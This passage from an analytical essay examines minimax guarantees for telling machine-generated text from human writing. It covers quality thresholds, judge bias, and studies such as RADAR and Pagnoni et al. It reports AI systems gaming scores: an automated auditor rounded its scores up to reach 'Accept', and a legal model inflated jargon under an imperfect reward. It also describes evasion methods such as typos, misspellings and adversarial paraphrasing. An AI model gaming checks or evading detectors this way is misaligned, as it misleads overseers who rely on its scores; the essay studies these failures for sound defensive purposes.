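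A designer may instead assume that the evader will never send a poor output because it would be useless. Nobody rejects anything, so people's weaker outputs still reach the detector and only the generator's set of outputs shrinks. The guarantee can then only rise with τ, as the table shows.

| Threshold | Filter, generator lacks b | Assumption, generator lacks b | Filter, generator has b | Assumption, generator has b |
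| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.714 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The last column gives a guarantee against a generator that could copy people perfectly, because the assumption rules out copying their weaker work. At τ = 0.85, the generator may send only a. The detector flags a and labels everything else as genuine, so it correctly labels all the generated outputs and 60% of the genuine ones.

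This detector treats weak writing as proof of a human author. If the evader sends d anyway, the detector misses every generated output and its accuracy falls to 30%, well below a coin toss. Users do this when they add typos to make a text seem human, as Jagadeesan and colleagues describe. A filter at the same threshold would have rejected d.

### Which human outputs generators miss

The threshold helped in the example because the generator lacked a fairly good output. A real generator might lack the best human writing, which would favour a high τ. It might instead lack the clumsy sentences and odd mistakes that people make, and then a high τ would exclude the text that helps detection.

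Evidence from early 2025 gave some reason to think that the gap lay at the top. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) presents a model that scores writing from 1 to 10, trained mainly on experts' edits of generated paragraphs. Passages by award-winning authors had a median score of 8.9. Passages by language models given only a short outline had medians between 4.8 and 6.6, depending on the model, so a threshold of 8 would have excluded at least half of each model's passages. However, the training data included 100 paragraphs by prize-winning authors, all scored 10, so the scorer may have learned to recognise such authors as well as good writing.

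Later that year, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, closed the gap for short passages by fine-tuning ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, at a median cost of $81 per author. Readers with graduate training in creative writing had strongly preferred human passages to those from ordinary prompting, but they slightly preferred the fine-tuned model's passages to the human ones, choosing them for quality about 58% of the time. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from ordinary prompting but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned model. No plausible quality threshold would have excluded the fine-tuned model's passages, though another detector might do better than Pangram, so this result does not make the model a perfect imitator.

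Many systems choose each token only from the most likely candidates, which avoids nonsense but also excludes some tokens that human writers choose. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Limiting the model to its ten most likely tokens excludes about 18% of human choices, and limiting it to fifty excludes about 8%. In a separate test on GPT-2 models, the limit of ten excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 12% of those in function words.

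Their data also show that detection got easier when the generator had fewer options and the human texts stayed the same. They trained simple classifiers on two features, how predictable a text is and how varied its wording is. When they cut the number of permitted tokens from 15 to 1, the average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.924 to 0.988. These results need not follow the minimax rule exactly, because they come from particular classifiers and from models that were not trying to evade them. In one follow-up test, a looser rule made GPT-2 XL slightly easier to detect. A minimax generator could have ignored the extra options, but GPT-2 XL sampled from them.

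If texts that are harder to detect also tended to be worse, raising the quality threshold τ would remove the most evasive outputs first. Garcés Arias and colleagues compared 300 human quality ratings with a classifier's estimates of whether the texts were generated and found a correlation of only 0.10, which was not statistically significant. Most of the models in their study are several years old, but nothing in these results suggests that raising τ would reliably remove the outputs that are hardest to detect.

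### Scores that favour machine-like text

A filter also needs a way to measure Q, and with a poor measure it can remove the wrong outputs. Messina's fluency score, for example, is higher for tokens to which a language model assigns high probability. Human writers regularly choose unlikely tokens, so they score lower for some of the choices that distinguish them from a machine.

Suppose such a score gives b 0.5 instead of 0.8. At τ = 0.55, the filter passes a and c but rejects b. The generator can produce everything that passes, so the guarantee is 0.5, whereas with the correct scores it would have been 0.667.

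Using a language model to judge quality can have the same effect. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu tested several models on 1,120 pairs of human and generated texts in which the human text counted as the better one. GPT-4o chose the human text only 7.5% of the time, while the newer o3 chose it 68% of the time, so the bias varies between models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models still favour their own outputs when applying a list of explicit criteria.

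A scorer can also err the other way. The model that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained picked the human text in 99.8% of the same pairs. Pangram, which estimates authorship and not quality, picked it every time. If a quality score tracks authorship this closely, the filter partly detects authorship and may reject a good text merely because it reads like a machine's.

### Disagreement about quality

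There may be no single correct Q to measure. In the study of authors' styles, readers with graduate training strongly preferred the human passages to those generated by ordinary prompting, while other college-educated readers preferred the generated ones. The trained readers agreed moderately with one another about quality, with a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the other readers (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The same pair of texts could therefore satisfy the quality conditions for one group and fail them for the other.

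Automated judges can hardly do better than this where people disagree. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews several studies and concludes that well-prompted language models agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another. This counts in the models' favour, but agreement between people is a low standard for some tasks. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a model's scores correlated with the average of three human raters at 0.58 for image generation and only 0.16 for inventing acronyms. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports 0.82 for a more clearly defined task, scoring answers to questions about images.

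The largest recent test, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), covers 21 models, including the strongest available in April 2026. It compares their verdicts on pairs of replies with human verdicts or known answers. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences, the model with the highest kappa agreed with people 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Some of this gap probably arises because the 85% excludes ties. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the same model's kappa was 0.84. Automated scoring therefore seems much safer for Messina's first phase of prompts, on facts and calculation, than for his third, on introspection and empathy.

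Repeating a measurement doesn't show whether it is right. Norman and colleagues found two models that gave nearly the same verdicts every time but clearly favoured a reply based on its position in the pair. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on two abilities. They scored 0.945 on ignoring irrelevant changes to a text but only 0.319 on responding to relevant ones. A judge like this could give a reply the same passing score after someone had made it worse.

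### Errors near the threshold

A filter uses the score only to decide whether an output passes, so errors matter most for outputs close to τ, which are also the hardest to score. When two passages differed by at most half a point on the ten-point scale of Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, an individual expert preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when the difference was more than three points.

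In the four-output example, suppose random errors let c pass the 0.7 threshold a quarter of the time and make b fail a quarter of the time. The surviving human outputs then have weights 0.4 for a, 0.225 for b and 0.05 for c. The share of b is one-third, and the guarantee drops from 0.714 to 0.667.

A scorer that is consistently too strict can do more damage. If it marks everything down by 0.15, b fails and the guarantee is 0.5. If it marks everything up by 0.1, c passes and the guarantee is 0.667. The designer could correct either error by moving τ, but only after comparing the scores with reliable human ones. Errors of this kind are common:

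- *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small language models that scored on average 23 and 10 points higher than people did.
- In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o gave AI answers to a Polish legal examination higher marks than the human examiners gave, largely because it overlooked legal and logical weaknesses.
- *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that models grading essays differed widely in severity, and that providers changed or withdrew models without notice.

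The last finding means that τ = 0.7 may be a different standard next month. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) likewise shows that scores can shift when only the judge changes, and that a newer release of a judge is not necessarily more accurate.

A scorer that is given the pass mark may also adjust its scores to it. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes an automated research auditor that rounded its overall score up just enough to reach "Accept" in 17 of 23 cases. It could also identify a planted flaw as critical without lowering the score as far as its instructions required. The paper suggests having language models list their findings and using a fixed formula to compute the verdict, which seems sensible for a quality filter too.

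Messina's gap condition is harder still to check, because it compares two replies to the same prompt. A judge may seem accurate overall mainly because its scores reflect which prompts tend to get good replies. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores across 5,000 prompts but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. The judge also gave equal scores to 67% of pairs, which satisfy the gap condition for any δ whether or not the replies are equally good. Asking the judge to compare two replies directly worked much better than having it score each one separately.

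### Raising the score without raising the quality

The errors so far have been accidental, but a generator that can test its outputs against the scorer has an incentive to look for errors in its favour. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with an imperfect measure of answer quality as its reward. After training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

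*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case in which a prompt change raised a score for good explanations from 23% to 80%. The new prompt made the system copy the expected vocabulary but did not make it more precise at finding defects. The paper also cautions that an imperfect score need not lead to worse outputs. A score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every output correctly, so the highest-scoring output is still the best one. With a threshold, however, even a constant error can change which outputs pass.

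For the same reason, accuracy at the top of the scale matters most if τ is high. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes the related claim that the outcome of training depends on how accurate the score is among high-quality replies, not on its average error.

A generator that inflates its scores does not necessarily weaken the best possible guarantee. Suppose it adds jargon to c until the result passes the filter at τ = 0.7. People never write this version, so a detector that has seen it can flag it every time. But if the designer trusted the filter and never considered such an output, the detector may treat it as genuine.

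### What the evader needs

An assumed threshold instead needs a reason why the evader can't use anything below it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examine similar assumptions in research on attacks against image classifiers. They sort attackers by action space, meaning the inputs an attacker may send, and look for a realistic case of each type.

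| Action space | What the attacker may send | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes nobody can notice | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would seem real to a person | An advertisement with hidden commands for a voice assistant |
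| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition |

Each limit follows from what the attacker is trying to do. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will accept odd cropping or a large border, but they must be able to follow the fight. The stream can therefore differ greatly from the original, and a limit on the number of changed pixels would exclude attacks that pirates use. A spammer has no original to preserve and can write a message from scratch, as long as it advertises the product.

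Gilmer and colleagues found that most research on defences assumed tiny changes to a randomly chosen image, but they could find no real attacker who needed the changes to be invisible. A common example was a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. They point out that someone who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over instead.

A quality threshold is most like a content constraint, because the output has to serve a purpose and the evader can write it from scratch. The score should measure whether the output serves that purpose. For a student, Q might be the expected mark and τ the mark the student needs. For a spammer, Q should measure whether readers still understand the offer. Spammers have long misspelled words on purpose to get past filters, and a threshold based on fluency would wrongly exclude this standard method, since a misspelled message can still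 be useful to the spammer.

Evaders also differ in how much quality they need. A student who only has to pass can use essays that a student aiming for the top mark cannot, so the assumed threshold τ must be low enough to cover the least demanding evader the guarantee is meant to include. In the four-output example, lowering τ from 0.7 to 0.5 would reduce the guarantee from 0.80 to 0.70.

### The cost of a wrong feasible set

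Suppose a detector guarantees a detection rate of d for every permitted strategy, but a share η of the generated outputs lies outside the feasible set. The detector still catches at least a share d of the permitted outputs. It may catch none of the others, so the overall detection rate is at least

(1 − η)d.

If d = 0.70 and η = 0.1, the guarantee falls to 0.63. The false positive rate stays the same because the genuine outputs have not changed. (The formula requires the permitted outputs, taken alone, to follow a permitted strategy. This is true when the model limits each output separately, as τ does, but it can fail when the limit applies to the distribution as a whole.)

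The actual rate can be higher, since the detector may catch some outputs it was not designed for. In the two-rule game, the detector catches 60% of outputs in the permitted styles and 16% of those in the unforeseen third style. If the generator uses the third style a tenth of the time, the detection rate is 55.6%, compared with the 54% that the formula guarantees.

A small η is plausible when the outsiders are accidents, such as an occasional reply that the filter scores wrongly, but much less plausible once an evader learns which outputs escape and can send only those. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrate this with the best defence then available for recognising handwritten digits, which was designed to withstand a small change to each pixel. They left the digit alone and altered the background as much as they liked. A person could still read every digit, but the defence's accuracy against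 the attack was 0%.

A designer who doubts the limits can choose a larger feasible set and accept a lower guarantee. If the larger set guarantees a detection rate of 0.55 at the same false positive rate, it gives better assurance whenever η exceeds 1 − 0.55/0.70, or about 21%. An evader who can learn may push η past that level quickly. But a larger set also risks over-robustification.

An accurate filter prevents one of these errors, since nothing below τ reaches the detector. But the filter doesn't check the assumption about what the generator can write. If a new version of the generator learns to write b, the guarantee fails, as it did in the three-reply game when the machine learned to write C.

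## What experiments show about worst-case detection

Experiments can show that a worst-case guarantee is too high, but they can rarely show that one holds. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the outputs from one evasion method, 90% from another and 40% from a third. If the feasible set includes all three methods, the detector's guaranteed detection rate is at most 40%. It may be lower, because a fourth, untested method might reduce detection to 10%.

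An experiment can establish a guarantee if the feasible set consists of a finite list of methods and random mixtures of them. A researcher who tests every method on the list then knows the worst case, apart from sampling error, because the detection rate against a mixture is an average of the rates against its parts. Sampling error is easy to reduce by testing more outputs. If a detector catches all of 1,000 independent outputs from one method, its miss rate against that method is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But those tests give no information about a different method.

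A detector's low score limits only that detector's guarantee. In the live Turing tests behind the benchmark by Hager and colleagues, interrogators identified the machine only 39.9% of the time when it played an introverted student. A judge who reversed all the interrogators' answers would have been right 60.1% of the time, so this machine was not a perfect imitator.

### Choosing a detector for a list of threats

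In *Threat Scenarios and Best Practices for Neural Fake News Detection*, Pagnoni, Garciarena and Tsvetkov (2022) looked for the detector with the best worst-case performance against attackers who use language models to write fake news. They sorted these attackers by their resources. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the strongest generator they tested was GPT-3, from 2020.

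| What the attacker can do | Estimated cost | Reported worst-case accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use an existing generator | $0 to about $130,000 | 92.8% |
| Adapt a known generator to a new subject | $100,000 or more | 74.3% |
| Train a new generator | $100,000 to over $1 million | 64.8% |

An attacker with an existing generator can still choose how it samples each token from the model's probabilities. It can sample from all tokens, from a fixed number of the most likely ones (top-k sampling), or from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold, here 96% (nucleus sampling). Pagnoni and colleagues trained detectors on text from one sampling rule and tested them on text from the others. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

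| Detector trained on | Attacker uses all tokens | Attacker uses top-k | Attacker uses nucleus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tokens | – | −28.6 | −21.9 |
| Top-k | −43.2 | – | −21.3 |
| Nucleus | −8.6 | +2.4 | – |

Training on nucleus sampling has the smallest worst-case loss of accuracy, 8.6 points, so the paper recommends it. The reported accuracy of 92.8% on GPT-3's text does not include this loss, because the detector's training data and the attacker's text came from the same sampling rule. A loss of average size would reduce it to about 84%. Any attacker can also write short posts, which are harder still to detect. For the largest GPT-2 model, accuracy fell from 96.4% on texts of 256 tokens to 76.4% on texts of 32.

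For the second kind of attacker, Pagnoni and colleagues adapted five generators to news about Covid-19 and tested two detectors, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, that had trained only on general web text. These two generators were the hardest to detect:

| Detector | Adapted GPT-2 XL | Adapted GPT-Neo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ELECTRA | 78.6% | 74.3% |
| RoBERTa | 69.6% | 79.5% |

Pagnoni and colleagues recommend ELECTRA because its lowest accuracy is higher than RoBERTa's. A mixed strategy that used ELECTRA for 70% of texts, chosen at random, and RoBERTa for the rest would do slightly better, with an accuracy of about 75.8% against either generator. This figure covers only the five generators on the list and one subject. They acknowledge that accuracy will change with how far the attacker's subject is from the training texts.

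The last scenario has no finite list of generators, since an attacker could train a new one. Pagnoni and colleagues used GPT-3 as the new generator and trained the detector on the largest of the others. The detector's accuracy was 64.8%, so it cannot guarantee more than that against such an attacker. This result would have been hard to predict from experiments with GPT-2 alone, where detectors trained on the second-largest model lost an average of only 2.1 points when tested on the largest.

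A very high score can also come from an accident in the data. One detector reached 99.9% accuracy because the human articles in its training data had extra spaces before punctuation marks. On texts without this difference, its accuracy was about 60%.

### Combining detectors against several attacks

Detectors with different weaknesses may have a better worst case together than any of them alone. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) proposed a minimax way to combine them, and *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) developed it further. Both papers concern images that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them.

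Granese and colleagues combine several detectors, each of which estimates the probability that an image has been altered. The combined estimate is a weighted average, with weights chosen for each image to minimise the largest KL divergence between any one detector's estimate and the combined estimate. This can be seen as a game against an opponent who picks the detector that disagrees most with the combination. Granese and colleagues use the minimax theorem to swap the order in which the weights and the detector are chosen, which gives a problem that a standard algorithm can solve.

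The divergence is a convex function of the individual detector's estimate, so the largest divergence belongs to the detector with the highest or the lowest estimate, and the combined estimate depends only on these two. If three detectors put the probability of alteration at 10% and a fourth puts it at 90%, the ordinary average is 30% but the minimax combination gives 50%. A single alarm therefore counts for much more than it would in a vote, which is useful if each attack is visible to only one detector, but it also means that one faulty detector can make genuine images look suspicious.

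The opponent in this game chooses among detectors, not among altered images. A small divergence from an inaccurate detector does not help detection, so, as Granese and colleagues state, the combination protects against an attack only if at least one of the detectors is good at spotting it.

The experiments combined four simple detectors and compared the result with NSS, the best earlier supervised detector for such attacks. One test used 13 attacks on images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. In the joint test, a detector succeeded on a photograph only if it flagged every altered version. The table gives areas under the ROC curve.

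| Detector | Lowest area against 12 of the attacks | Area against the other attack | Area against all 13 together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSS | 0.993 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Minimax combination | 0.973 | 0.912 | 0.889 |

NSS was almost perfect against 12 attacks, but it usually rated images altered by the remaining attack as less suspicious than genuine ones. Testing only the 12 would not have revealed this weakness. The combination was slightly less accurate than NSS against those 12 attacks but had a much better worst case.

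Even so, the combination would have to flag about 41% of genuine photographs to catch 95% of the altered ones in the joint test. In another test on the same photographs, with a single different attack, its area was 0.534, so its worst case over the whole list is barely better than chance.

Granese and colleagues also bound the error rate for attacks that are not on the list. If "altered" means the same thing for old and new attacks, the error rate rises by at most twice the total variation distance between the old altered images and the new ones. With an old error rate of 5% and a distance of 0.1, the new error rate is at most 25%. At a distance of 0.5, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. An attacker has good reason to make the new images very different from the old ones.

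The attackers so far targeted only the classifier. When they also targeted the detectors, the combination's area for one group of attacks fell from 0.959 to 0.365. Granese and colleagues then trained stronger detectors on attacks of this kind, and the new combination reached 0.546, compared with 0.362 for the best single detector. They argue that an attacker would need full access to every detector in use, which could be prohibitively expensive, but they leave this question to future work. Until someone settles it, a guarantee that relies on this expense covers only uninformed attackers.

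### Training a detector against a paraphraser

Another approach is to train a model to search for evasions while the detector learns to catch them. In *RADAR* (2023), Hu, Chen and Ho trained a detector together with a paraphraser, a language model that rewrites generated text. They had another language model continue the openings of 160,000 human-written web documents. The paraphraser rewrote these continuations and received a higher reward when the detector assigned a higher probability that a person had written the result. The detector trained on the human documents, the original continuations and the paraphrases. Training alternated between updating the paraphraser and updating the detector.

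Hu and colleagues then tested the detector on text from eight language models, with and without paraphrasing. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve for their detector and three earlier ones. Log rank measures how highly a language model ranks a text's tokens among its predictions, and entropy measures how uncertain those predictions are.

| Detector | No paraphrasing | RADAR's paraphraser | A different paraphraser | Lowest |
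| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 | 0.856 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 | 0.472 |
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 | 0.209 |

Log rank was the best detector of text without paraphrasing, but it had the worst result overall. RADAR had by far the best worst case, and it held up against a paraphraser not used in its training, which is good evidence that training against an opponent helps. But these figures are averages over four datasets. Against that paraphraser, RADAR's area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.955 for news to 0.763 for essays by non-native speakers of English.

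The area of 0.922 also shows how far the paraphraser was from perfect imitation, which would have reduced the area to 0.5. Because the detector beat this paraphraser, the experiment does not show how it would do against a stronger one. In their acknowledgements, Hu and colleagues thank two people for examples that weaken RADAR's detection.

The detector also had not reached its best possible performance. For one of the eight language models, giving generated text slightly more weight in training raised the area from 0.906 to 0.937 without paraphrasing and from 0.892 to 0.920 with the different paraphraser. At a minimax optimum, no change could improve the detector's worst case.

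The researchers stopped training when the detector no longer improved on validation texts, which included human and generated texts but no paraphrases. They therefore did not choose the final version by its worst-case performance. Even a better stopping rule might not find an equilibrium. In the two-rule game, a generator facing rule A moves to style 2, the detector switches to rule B, the generator returns to style 1, and the detector returns to rule A. If each player always responds to the other's latest choice, this cycle can repeat forever.

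The paraphraser's reward included no quality threshold. It depended only on the detector's output and an incentive to vary the text, so the paraphraser could in principle have earned it with text that nobody would want. Hu and colleagues later had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate paraphrases of 100 documents and found that quality had improved during training. But no individual paraphrase had to meet a minimum standard, so the search may waste effort on outputs that no evader could use.

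### What convergence to an equilibrium would cover

To produce training data in languages that have few safety examples, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, train a generator together with a classifier that separates unsafe content from benign content. The generator writes new samples based on existing ones and learns from those that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier then trains on its mistakes. They say they prove that this process converges to a Nash equilibrium, which in a zero-sum game is the same as a saddle point.

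A classifier that reached this equilibrium would have the best available guarantee. However, *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* defines the equilibrium relative to a set of strategies for each player, so the guarantee would cover only the generators in the model's set. A person could still write harmful text of a kind that none of them produces. A classifier can also be at equilibrium and still make many errors.

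The task also differs from telling people and machines apart, because a text is unsafe for its content, whoever wrote it. A generator that perfectly imitated benign text would be producing benign text, so the imitation argument does not imply that the value falls to chance. A proof of convergence in this game therefore gives little reason to expect a useful guarantee in Messina's.

Deng and colleagues report that their classifier, though much smaller than the previous best, beat it by nearly 10% on English benchmarks and ran 4.5 times as fast. These results support using the framework to make training data, but they measure average benchmark performance, not performance against an opponent who responds to the finished classifier.

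### Messina's training loop

Messina's own proposal for putting his game into practice changes the generator's aim. He replaces the human judge with a detector that gives each reply r a score D(r) between 0 and 1, which is higher when the reply is harder to detect. A language model then trains to maximise the reward

R(r) = −λ₁D(r) + λ₂Q̃(r) + λ₃ max(0, Q(r) − τ) + λ₄ max(0, δ − |Q(r) − Q(u)|)

where Q̃ is an approximate measure of quality, u is the human reply and the λs are positive weights. After each round of training, testers look for new replies that escape the detector. The detector trains on these, and the cycle repeats.

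This loop doesn't mirror the minimax structure of the game, although Messina writes that it does. The generator in the game tries to lower the judge's accuracy, whereas the first term of the reward penalises the model for being hard to detect, so training pushes the model to help the detector. Both could succeed completely if the model ended every reply with "written by an AI" and the detector looked for that phrase. D would be close to zero for every reply, but the detector would miss text from another model or text with the phrase deleted.

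The only opponents are the testers, who work by hand or with automated tools whose strength the note does not specify. A provider might still want a model that is easy to recognise. The result would be similar to a watermark without a secret key, and it would not show how well a generator could evade detection if it trained to do so.

The loop also mixes up authorship and harm. Messina describes the detector's training examples as recognisable, benign replies and stealthy, malign ones. A detector trained on these could learn to recognise harm instead of authorship. If it does learn to recognise authorship, the reward penalises harmless, helpful replies for sounding human.

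The last two terms are meant to enforce the quality conditions, but they only add bonuses, which other terms can outweigh, although Messina describes the reward as "strictly enforcing" the conditions. For example, suppose that τ is 6, δ is 1, the human reply scores 7, and Q̃ equals Q. Let the weight on D be 5 and the other three weights be 0.5 each.

| Machine's reply | Quality Q | Undetectability D | Meets both conditions | Reward |
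| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As good as the human reply and hard to detect | 7 | 0.9 | yes | 0.0 |
| Poor and easy to detect | 5 | 0.1 | no | 2.0 |
| Much better than the human reply and easy to detect | 10 | 0.1 | no | 6.5 |

The only reply that meets both conditions gets the lowest reward. Different weights could rank it above the poor reply, but no weights make δ a firm limit. Once a reply scores more than δ above the human one, the last term is zero and the other two quality terms keep rising, so widening the gap further increases the reward.

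A training loop closer to the game would reward the generator for high values of D and reject every reply that fails the quality conditions. The detector would then train against the remaining replies. This would resemble RADAR with a quality filter and have the same limitation, since the results would show only how the detector does against the generators that training happened to find.

### What a pilot with human judges could show

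Messina also proposes a pilot study with 30 prompts in each of his three phases, along with good human replies and their quality scores. Human judges would then try to identify two leading language models under fixed values of τ and δ, and the organisers would publish all the prompts, replies and analysis.

Such a study would fill a gap, because the Turing tests behind the benchmark by Hager and colleagues did not apply his quality conditions. But its sample would be small. If judges were right in 63 of 90 rounds (70%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 78%. For a single phase with 21 correct answers out of 30, it would run from about 52% to 83%. Adding judges would not remove this uncertainty, because they would all see the same prompts.

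The choice of opponent matters more than the sample size. If a pilot gives a language model only the prompts, without instructions to evade detection such as those to play the introverted student, the judges' accuracy could be well above their worst case. Accuracy clearly below 70% against either model would refute a 70% guarantee for those judges, but higher accuracy would not prove one.

Publishing the replies would be useful whatever the result, because other researchers could test software on the same pairs or combine the judges' answers, as Golub and colleagues did. They could also write more evasive replies to the same prompts and check whether these still meet the quality conditions.

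### Setting a false positive rate from a sample

A sample of genuine texts can support a guarantee about false positives, because genuine writers don't choose their texts to defeat the detector. Suppose a school has 999 essays it knows are genuine, and a detector gives every essay a score. The school flags a new essay if its score is among the 50 highest of the 1,000. If the new essay is genuine and comes from the same source as the others, and no scores are tied, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the chance of a false positive is 5%. This method is a simple case of conformal prediction. It works with any detector and requires no model of how people write.

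The 5% is an average over possible samples of 999 essays. With one particular sample, the actual rate would usually lie between about 3.7% and 6.4%. The 5% is also an average over writers, so the detector may flag some groups more often. The guarantee does not hold if the new essays come from a different population. For example, a threshold based on essays by native speakers does not guarantee a 5% rate for essays by non-native speakers.

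This method does not guarantee any particular detection rate. The school could instead set the threshold using 999 generated essays and limit the miss rate to 5% by the same calculation. That limit would hold only if future generated essays came from the same source as the sample, and an evader can break this assumption by changing the generator, the instructions or the final text.
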